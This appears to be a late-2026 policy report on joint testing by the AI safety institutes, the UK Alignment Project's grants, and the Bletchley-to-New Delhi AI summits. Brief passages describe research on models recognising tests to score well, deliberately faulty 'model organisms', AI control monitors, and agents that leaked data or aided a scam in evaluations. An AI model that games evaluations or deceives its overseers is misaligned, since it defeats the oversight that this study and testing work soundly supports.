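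### Who designs the tests and who runs them

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues examined how the members had divided this work. They used the public reports to make one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in all. Each record shows whether the institute led the work, designed new parts of it or only did translation and analysis. It also shows whether the institute ran any models, whether it had direct access to them and what credit it received in the reports. Three researchers coded the material independently and settled their differences by discussion.

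| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises with a lead or design role | Exercises in which it ran models | Named authors, second and third reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12, 12 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4, 11 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, did not take part |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5, 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7, 14 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3, 6 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7, 7 |
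| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4, 4 |

The institutes that led each exercise ran the main tests and built the tools for scoring the answers. Four other institutes added substantial new parts or variations to the third exercise, and all but Kenya's are on record as running models too. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

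The members have shared credit more widely than control. Australia had more named authors on the third report than either leader, and Canada had nine named authors but no recorded model runs. Adan and colleagues treat credit separately because an institute can be a co-author without being able to repeat the test. If Kenya's government wanted to know whether a newer model would still write phishing messages in Kiswahili, its institute would have suitable tasks from the exercises but, as far as the records show, no practice in running them.

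The researchers acknowledge gaps in the evidence. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are effectively blank. The later reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and some roles may be missing only because nobody recorded them. The author counts are estimates based on the order of names.

They argue that the automated judges performed worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the infrastructure, but this conclusion needs more caution. Kiswahili fits the pattern, but Singapore, which ran the tests, handled Hindi itself. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, although Japan helped lead it. A shortage of training data probably explains some of the failures in Telugu and Kiswahili.

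### Since the third exercise

The Network does not seem to have published a fourth joint exercise by early December 2026, but smaller groups have continued testing together. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes. They gave three agents 11 ordinary office and customer-service scenarios, such as handling a refund or setting up a new employee's accounts. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per agent in its own environment, for a total of 660 runs.

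The two institutes tried to fix several faults of the July exercise. They modelled the simulated tools on real ones and replaced obviously fake names and email addresses. They also gave the judge 5 to 15 specific conditions for each task. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software) rather than "sensitive information". When people checked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the judge on 6–7% of the verdicts about whether the agent had done the job correctly and on 18% of those about safety. Those rates look better than July's, although the tasks were different.

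The institutes also recorded when a safety condition never applied, for example because the agent failed to send the email in which it could have leaked data. In South Korea's runs, this was true of 82% of the conditions for the weakest agent, so a simple pass rate could have made that agent look careful.

The two sets of scores were still far apart. The best agent did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of South Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups, including the software that connected the agents to their tools. Both ranked the three agents in the same order, which suggests that such a test can show which agent is safer even when the scores mean little outside the laboratory that produced them. A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two products, but not for a government that wants to set a limit, because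 the same agent could pass in one country and fail in another.

A fourth joint exercise would be a good way to prepare for the Network's planned guidance on testing agents. It would be especially useful if the members ran the same agents in several laboratories and looked for the causes of any differences in their scores until the scores agreed, as the three institutes did with school maths problems in 2024.

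## Funding alignment research together

Joint tests can show that an AI agent leaks passwords or helps a fraudster, but working out how to build one that won't requires alignment research. AISI leads the main attempt by governments to fund this research together. Its fund, the Alignment Project, announced its first grants in February 2026. By August, AISI no longer expected to hold a second round that year.

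### The backers and their money

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), as well as venture capital for start-ups. The founding backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Two British public research funders also joined, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

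Total funding rose to £27 million in February 2026, when British ministers announced new backers at the New Delhi summit. The largest new sum in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* was £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Australia's institute and several charitable and private investors also joined, bringing the number of backers to 16, including AISI itself. Only three of the Network's ten members, Britain, Canada and Australia, are among the backers.

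The announcements give separate figures for only a few backers, so the companies' share of the total is unclear. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits and researchers use all of them, OpenAI and Amazon alone supplied almost 40% of the total.

### How AISI chose 60 projects

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers from any country could apply.

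Applicants began with a short expression of interest. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), called research sponsors, judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet every criterion. AISI's *How to apply* set the first decisions for one week after the deadline, so the sponsors had to review more than 100 applications a day unless they started early.

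Each of the 101 shortlisted teams worked with a sponsor for about a month to improve its plan and budget. The sponsors took no part in the final assessment, because they might have argued for projects they had helped to shape. A separate panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board chose to fund 60 projects in eight countries.

About 7.5% of applications therefore succeeded. Most rejections came at the first stage, and 59% of shortlisted teams received funding. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, near the middle of the official range of £50,000 to £1 million.

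Both figures are rough. Some of the support may have been computing credits or investment rather than cash, and a few large grants could have raised the average well above what a typical team got. Most projects were to last between six months and two years, so the same sum might pay for a small team or for one researcher. The success rate is also a poor measure of how many good proposals went unfunded, since some of the 800 were probably ineligible or off topic.

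The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded are a better guide. Funding them too, at the average grant, would have cost about £18 million. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more "already-vetted, high-quality projects", which suggests that the fund ran short of money before it ran short of good proposals. At the average grant, £5.6 million is enough for about 12 projects.

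The Alignment Project's payment terms suit universities better than small organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would normally pay monthly in arrears, after they had reported progress. A university can cover a researcher's salary in the meantime, but a two-person non-profit may struggle to. AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

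### What the researchers are trying to find out

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security, even when they try to. Researchers usually call this AI control, and one answer might be to have another model check an agent's actions before they take effect. The second question is how to design systems that don't try to endanger collective security at all. A complete answer to the second would make the first much less important, but nobody has one, so it makes sense to fund work on both.

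The project closest to the national institutes' own work is at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, where three research groups are studying test awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. The ELLIS Institute says the grant will pay for five full-time researchers for two years. The groups plan to release benchmarks for measuring test awareness, methods for detecting it inside a model and code for steering a model away from it. They will also publish instructions for making "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. If these tools work, an institute could find out whether a model scored well because it behaves well or because it recognised the test.

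LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a different kind of AI called Scientist AI. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions and lies, and they can pick up bad behaviour from them. LawZero's system would track where a statement came from and how far to trust it, so the model could learn that somebody made a claim without treating the claim as true. One part of Scientist AI would then propose hypotheses and another would check them. LawZero wants to train the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it judges hypotheses without pursuing aims of its own, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. The two parts would communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, but this helps only if the messages match what the system is really computing, which is hard to verify.

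Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that repeatedly adjust a model's weights during training to reduce its errors. Many different sets of weights can do equally well on the training data, and developers cannot easily predict which one an optimiser will produce. With one set, the model might follow the intended rule, and with another, it might use a shortcut that stops working, or does harm, once the model is in use. They are testing an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could work out beforehand which kinds of solution are likely. They will test it at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. Of the three projects, this one is probably the furthest from practical use, but it would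 be the most widely useful if it worked, because every large model needs an optimiser.

Other grants went to people who do not normally work on AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to deployed AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and forget. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two further projects. Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

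AISI announced the awards in February 2026 and the default project length is a year, so the public accounts of these projects still describe plans rather than findings. Every team must send AISI a final report, which the fund's staff will check against what the team promised. Publishing those reports together, including the ones on failed projects, would let the other backers see what they had paid for.

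### The second round that did not open

When the British government announced the awards in February, it said a second round would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) website still said so in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

AISI pointed researchers to its other academic grants, which it expects to continue. Those it has offered before would not replace a £1 million alignment grant, because they are smaller and cover different subjects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £50,000 to £200,000 per project for subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, and a scheme on society's resilience to AI, which closed after 20 projects were selected. AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants in 2025 that they could revise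 their proposals for a later round.

The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the fund left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of its Alignment Team founded Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent, in 2026 with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment organisation. They plan for it to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and a large office in Berkeley. AISI has not linked their departure to the fund, and a shortage of money may also have played a part. The government did allocate £120 million to AISI in October, but that was two months after the website changed.

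Whatever the reason, the episode exposed a weakness in the fund's design. The fund had 16 backers but only one organiser, so when AISI stopped, the others had no round to put money into. A successor would be safer if a second institute, perhaps Canada's, could also run the selection.

### What the backers gain by pooling

Joining the fund gave Australia's institute access to an expert review that it would have struggled to organise while it was still setting itself up. OpenAI similarly said it chose the fund because AISI already had a selection process under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Applicants also benefit because they can reach many funders with one form.

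The backers can also fund different kinds of projects. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, but 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Some backers accept applications from companies and may take a share of the business in return for funding, whereas universities and non-profits usually get ordinary grants.

Each funder in the Alignment Project may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants, so calling the money "pooled" is slightly misleading. The funders share an application process more than a single fund. This makes it easier for a cautious government or company to join, but it also gives each of them some control over what its money supports.

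### Whether company money compromises the research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, and the fund pays for research that might show such models to be unsafe, so a company might favour projects that suit it. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process, and the timing supports this, since teams submitted their full proposals four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, also helps to administer the grant. But a company that joined before the next round could use its right to score applications separately, and OpenAI's assurance would not bind it.

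Some members of the advisory board also have awkward connections. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that one adviser, Zico Kolter, was a member of OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organisation, LawZero, received a grant. The board guides the fund's research focus, while the assessment panel and selection board handle individual applications. AISI says it takes conflicts of interest into account from the first review onwards, but its account of LawZero's project does not explain how it dealt with Bengio's two roles. There is no sign that he influenced the award, and a fund that excluded every expert with a connection to an applicant would have few left, but AISI could have settled the matter by saying who stayed out of the decision.

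The rules on publication are a bigger weakness. Researchers own what they produce, and the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it and let others use it. But when applicants asked whether funders could restrict publication, AISI replied that this would depend on the project and the source of the money. A company that wanted to protect its reputation would gain more from delaying one embarrassing paper than from influencing which of 101 proposals won. The fund could prevent such delays by guaranteeing every grantee the right to publish, except for details that would help an attacker.

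The sums in the Alignment Project are small compared with what the same companies have since promised the British government. On 24 October 2026 the government announced a laboratory to study biological risks from AI and allocated £100 million to it. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, about 18 times its gift to the alignment fund, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The two companies could therefore supply up to two thirds of the laboratory's announced resources, by their own valuation of their contributions.

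Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and a laboratory cannot pay salaries with them. They also tie the laboratory to the companies' products. A government that already relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for voluntary access to their models would have more to lose by criticising them in public if it also relied on them for much of a laboratory's computing.

Refusing all help from the companies would also have a drawback, because the fund's researchers would have to work on weaker models and their findings might not hold for the strongest ones. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted how much a voluntary coalition could do while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. Taking the help is reasonable as long as the companies cannot choose the projects or hold back the results.

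Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company, although joining one would have given them easier access to models. They want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They still expect to work with the companies where their interests match.

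### How the sum compares

In July 2025, £15 million was a substantial amount for this field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's main backer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The British government was already spending more on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million.

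Private funding has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and would likely commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures include security work and training new people for the field, which is partly why the 2024 figure is much higher than Transformer's. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, nearly ten times the funding for the whole Alignment Project.

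Individual organisations now receive sums about as large as the fund or much larger. The research non-profit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The industry's own scheme has been smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of just over $5 million for 11 grantees.

| Funding | Amount | What it pays for |
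| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 projects |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million (about $79 million) | One British public research programme |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, one round | Over $5 million | 11 grantees |
| FAR.AI, from several funders in 2025 | Over $30 million | One non-profit |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | Over $70 million | One non-profit, for two years |
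| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million | One non-profit |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | AI safety research, security and building up the field |

The former AISI researchers have more than four times as much for their new organisation as the fund had for 60 projects, although $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well they recruit and how much computing they need. They also got the money faster. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports six weeks between the first conversation and the confirmed grant, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its public list of winners. A public fund will always be slower because it has to run a fair competition and check how taxpayers' money is spent, but seven months is a long time when new models appear every few weeks.

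Another £27 million from governments would make less difference now than the same amount did in 2025. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Governments can still help with the shortage of people by running open competitions, which attract economists and mathematicians who have no contacts among the private donors. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant for outside research, but that is unlikely to match an open call that drew applicants from 466 institutions.

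Governments can also offer money that does not come from the AI industry. Resolution predicts that the next large wave of donations will come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors may give researchers generous funding and not interfere with their work, but much of the donors' wealth would depend on the success of the companies whose models the researchers are examining.

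## Using summits to win commitments, from Bletchley to New Delhi

British ministers announced the Alignment Project's new backers in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, the fourth international AI summit since 2023. Attendees included 22 heads of state or government and the chief executives of several leading AI companies. Summits encourage such announcements because they give governments a deadline, and governments don't want to leave with nothing to announce. They are less effective at ensuring that governments follow through, because each new host brings a new theme.

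### How a summit produces an agreement

Each summit's host chooses the theme, which largely determines what governments can agree on. In 2023 Britain asked governments to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. In 2026 India wanted to discuss what AI could do for agriculture, healthcare and education, so it divided the work among seven groups on subjects such as skills, science and energy use.

Officials settle the wording of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that went to member states' officials on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. It differs from the final version almost only in spelling and grammar, and has "A", "B" and "C" in place of the signers' names. By then a government could still decide whether to sign, but it had probably missed its chance to add a sentence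 about dangerous models. A country that wants such a sentence has to propose it weeks or months before the summit.

The host also asks companies for promises of their own, usually in a separate document. The host cannot make them sign, so it can only get promises they will accept.

Ministers, officials and executives also use the week to make deals that need only a few parties. At the Paris summit in 2025, for example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced a reporting framework for AI developers. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it is meant to reinforce a voluntary code of conduct from 2023, part of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The framework has outlasted the summit, and companies should be using it to report on the promises they made in New Delhi a year later.

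### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration. The count fell from 15 to zero in a little over two years, while the number of signers roughly tripled.

| Summit | Signers of the main declaration | US | UK | China | References to AI safety |
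| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that frontier AI brought risks as well as opportunities and that they should cooperate more on safety. Russia was the most notable absentee. Countries and companies also agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before deployment. This was new, and it encouraged several countries to set up institutes. The parties have only partly kept that promise, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without British testing. The summit also led to a scientific report,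 which has lasted better. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented the latest edition in New Delhi.

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit six months later. It produced the plan for a network of institutes and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says sixteen developers signed. The group of governments was much smaller this time. China and India had signed at Bletchley, but neither signed the Seoul Declaration, nor did Brazil or South Africa. The smaller group made the declaration easier to agree on, but it consisted largely of countries that already worked together. At later summits, the hosts did little to follow up on the companies' promises.

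At the Paris summit in February 2025, France widened the group again and moved the focus to sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, although Britain had started the series fifteen months earlier. The British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did not do enough about AI's effects on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticized "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much European regulation could hold back innovation. Addressing the British objection could easily have made the American one worse, so there was no obvious compromise. The statement still had many signers, but without the United States, which has most of the leading developers, it could do little about frontier models.

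### What the New Delhi Declaration says

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was by far the largest of the four summits. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, and Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. Most attendees took no part in the negotiations. The public could visit more than 300 exhibitors, and Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described an event that was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

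The final text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of signers, has fewer than 1,000 words. A short section on each of its seven themes states a general aim and refers to a document or platform from one of the working groups.

| Theme | What the signers support | What they point to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI for every country | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
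| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of successful projects |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and suitable policies | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
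| Access for social empowerment | Cooperation that helps people get information and services | A platform for exchanging what has worked |
| Human capital | Training for workers and public officials | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times. For most items in the last column, the signers only "take note", a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without endorsing it. Governments could sign some of the documents separately, but few did. 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which concerns the summit's most popular subject.

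The section on secure and trusted AI is three sentences long. In the first, the signers call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most benefit from the technology. In the second, they note that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" is still important, and they recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In the third, they recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons and an accompanying guidance note, both voluntary.

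These sentences contain no promise to test a model or share the results. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. Its main argument for security is that people will use AI more if they trust it. That is probably true, but it does little to help a government decide what to do about a model that can break into company networks.

The word "safety" had appeared earlier in the process. The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, and according to Singh and colleagues it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing and evaluating AI in developing countries. The draft of 10 February had already replaced these names with "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Trusted AI Commons". The two Commons look like the same project, so an engineer who needs a free testing tool may not lose anything by the change, but a diplomat who wants to cite the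 declaration in a later negotiation about dangerous models loses the reference to safety.

### Who signed, and why the total kept changing

News reports gave different totals because governments kept joining after the summit. On 20 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signers. The declaration came out late on 21 February, a day later than most people expected, with 88 signers. Its wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so the organisers probably spent the extra time collecting signatures.

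Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) broke the 88 down into 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February. The ministry's list now has 92 names. The last addition was Colombia, which is missing from an earlier list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Singh and colleagues write of 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

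The list of signatories is broad. It includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and twelve African countries, though not Nigeria or South Africa. Since all these governments could accept the text within days, it cannot have required much of any of them.

The American signature in New Delhi got the most attention because the United States had refused to sign in Paris. Brookings took it as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposed binding rules and new international bodies. This seems right, but the opposition was strong. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" the day before the declaration was published with the United States as a signatory. His statement is consistent with the signature because the declaration doesn't establish any global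 governance.

China signed too, though Perrigo found it "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the same week as Chinese New Year. This was the first time since Bletchley that the United States and China had both signed a summit's main declaration. That has some value, because it keeps the two governments in the same process and gives a later host something to build on. But at Bletchley they had accepted that frontier AI could be dangerous, whereas in New Delhi they agreed that its benefits should be shared. Neither country signed the main safety declarations of autumn 2026, so their New Delhi signatures were a poor guide to whether they would sign a more demanding text.

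Britain's change of mind is harder to explain. The New Delhi Declaration sets up no system of global governance and does not mention national security, so Britain's stated objections to the Paris text seem to apply to it too. Britain may have wanted to stay in step with the United States both times, though it did not give this reason in Paris.

### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues report that thirteen developers signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven of them:

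- from North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- from India: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

The companies' first promise is to develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the economy and to publish, by the next summit, what they learn from their own usage data. They will combine and anonymise the data to protect users. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, adds that they can publish directly or through international collaborations. This would give governments more evidence for decisions such as which workers to retrain.

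The promise is worth having because only the companies have this information, but each company decides which of its findings to publish. A developer could report that its model saves accountants time and leave out that its customers now employ fewer junior accountants.

The second promise is to improve how AI systems are tested in different languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes a plan for companies and governments to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, with flexibility in the choice of tools and methods. That flexibility makes it easier for a small Indian developer to take part alongside Google, but it also means two companies' results may not be comparable.

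Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this promise a massive step forward but explain how it could turn into box-checking. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often make tests for other languages by translating English ones, which can miss what their speakers need to know. For example, a health test written for a Western country may have few questions about tuberculosis, which is much less common there than in India, and translating the test into Hindi would not add more.

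Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests and people independent of the companies to run some of them. They point to Samiksha, a set of health tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long they want answers to be. They also ask companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped them what has improved.

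Whether the second promise helps with safety depends on what the companies choose to test. A company that tests its safeguards in Telugu could find problems like the phone scam that two agents helped with in the Network's 2025 exercise. But the promise covers how effective AI systems are across languages, so a company could probably keep it by testing only whether its model answers school questions correctly.

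The companies' usage findings are not due until the next summit, in June 2027. Work on languages has already begun. During the summit, Anthropic announced locally relevant evaluations with three partners, including Adalat AI, whose software Indian courts use. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima Process framework, and Brookings wrote in March that a second version was on the way. If the new version includes questions about the New Delhi promises, outsiders will be able to compare the companies' answers much more easily.

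### Deals on the side

The Network's members had arranged to meet during the summit, although India, the host, did not belong to the Network. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere started the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans to do safety research and train people in developing countries. The new group could help countries like Kenya that have had only a small part in the Network's joint tests. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also called for a global fund on AI with a target of $3 billion.

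On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to make its members less dependent on China for computer chips and minerals. The next day the American and Chinese governments both endorsed a declaration about sharing AI's benefits. Pax Silica will probably affect India's access to AI more than the declaration will, because it deals with the supply of chips and minerals.

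For the host, the largest results were commercial. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. The two biggest pledges total $210 billion, but Reliance plans to spend its $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group plans to invest its $100 billion by 2035. These sums help explain why a government would want to host a summit about adopting AI, since one about its dangers is unlikely to attract as many investors.

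### Whether New Delhi gave up on safety

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, thought the official results left out what mattered. He told Nolan (2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but the declaration does not mention the subject.

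Brakel's complaint is a little too broad. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of documents from the summit, includes one on AI and child safety, though the declaration does not mention it. His case is stronger on loss of control and national security, which the companies' promises do not cover either. Perrigo noted that the promises do not overtly refer to the earlier summits' work on risk.

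The business consultancy DGA Group similarly concluded in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that safety was "not a core summit theme". Amnesty International complained that even the language about sharing AI's benefits lacked substantive commitments, according to techUK's *Key outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit*.

This change began before India's summit, however. The Paris statement had already moved away from the extreme risks that dominated Bletchley, and the American government had made clear that it disliked talk about safety. If India had insisted on a Bletchley-style text in 2026, the United States might well have again refused to sign.

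Defenders of the New Delhi summit also argue that its new theme was better for most of the world. Singh and colleagues say that developing countries need to know who controls the computing power and data behind AI, and whether AI will work for their people. They worry that rules written mainly with frontier developers in mind could entrench those developers' lead. Carnegie India helped organise an event alongside the summit, so it is not neutral, but the argument is serious. A health ministry that cannot get a model to work in its patients' language already has a problem, and the first two summits did little to address it.

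New Delhi added about 30 countries to the 58 that Paris had attracted, and gave a developing country control of the agenda for the first time. Singh and colleagues think later hosts will find that hard to reverse. It is less accurate to say that New Delhi brought in countries that earlier summits had left out, since many had already attended Paris and India itself had signed at Bletchley.

Brookings adds that safety work continued at the technical level. Bengio presented his report, the OECD held a session on transparency, and civil-society groups discussed how to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks. Most of this work would have continued without the summit, because the institutes, the scientific report and the Alignment Project had their own staff and money.

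The Trusted AI Commons is an exception because it came out of the summit's own working groups. Its success will depend on whether somebody maintains it. Singh and colleagues warn that its sister project, the Global AI Impact Commons, will become an unreliable archive without constant checking, a permanent home and stable funding. They also suggest including projects that failed. The same advice applies to the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools, which go out of date faster than stories about farming projects.

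The critics therefore seem to be right about the commitments, though the defenders are right about who took part. Technical work can show a government that a model is dangerous, but it cannot replace a promise by leaders and companies to act on that finding. The summits had been one of the few places to get such promises from both at once.

It is less clear how much more India could have got. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that other countries have little leverage over frontier AI because they produce almost none of it. But India probably had some room to ask more of the companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all signed the Seoul commitments less than two years earlier. India could have asked them to report in New Delhi on how they had kept those promises, which would have required neither a new promise nor the American government's signature. Stuart Russell,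 a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, saw any commitments at all as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. That will be more likely if each host checks on the promises made at the previous summit.

### The next summit

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, its two priorities are using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The second priority puts safety back on the official agenda, alongside trustworthiness and responsibility.

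In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to run the preparations (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). She used to lead CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports a budget of almost 6 million Swiss francs for organising the event.

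Singh and colleagues had suggested in April that Switzerland start talks on a CERN-like institution to test AI models independently for the whole world. Gianotti would be a natural choice to lead these talks, but they are not among the two official priorities. The institution would help countries and start-ups that cannot afford their own tests, but it would need money and, for tests before release, access to American models, which even AISI could not count on in 2026.

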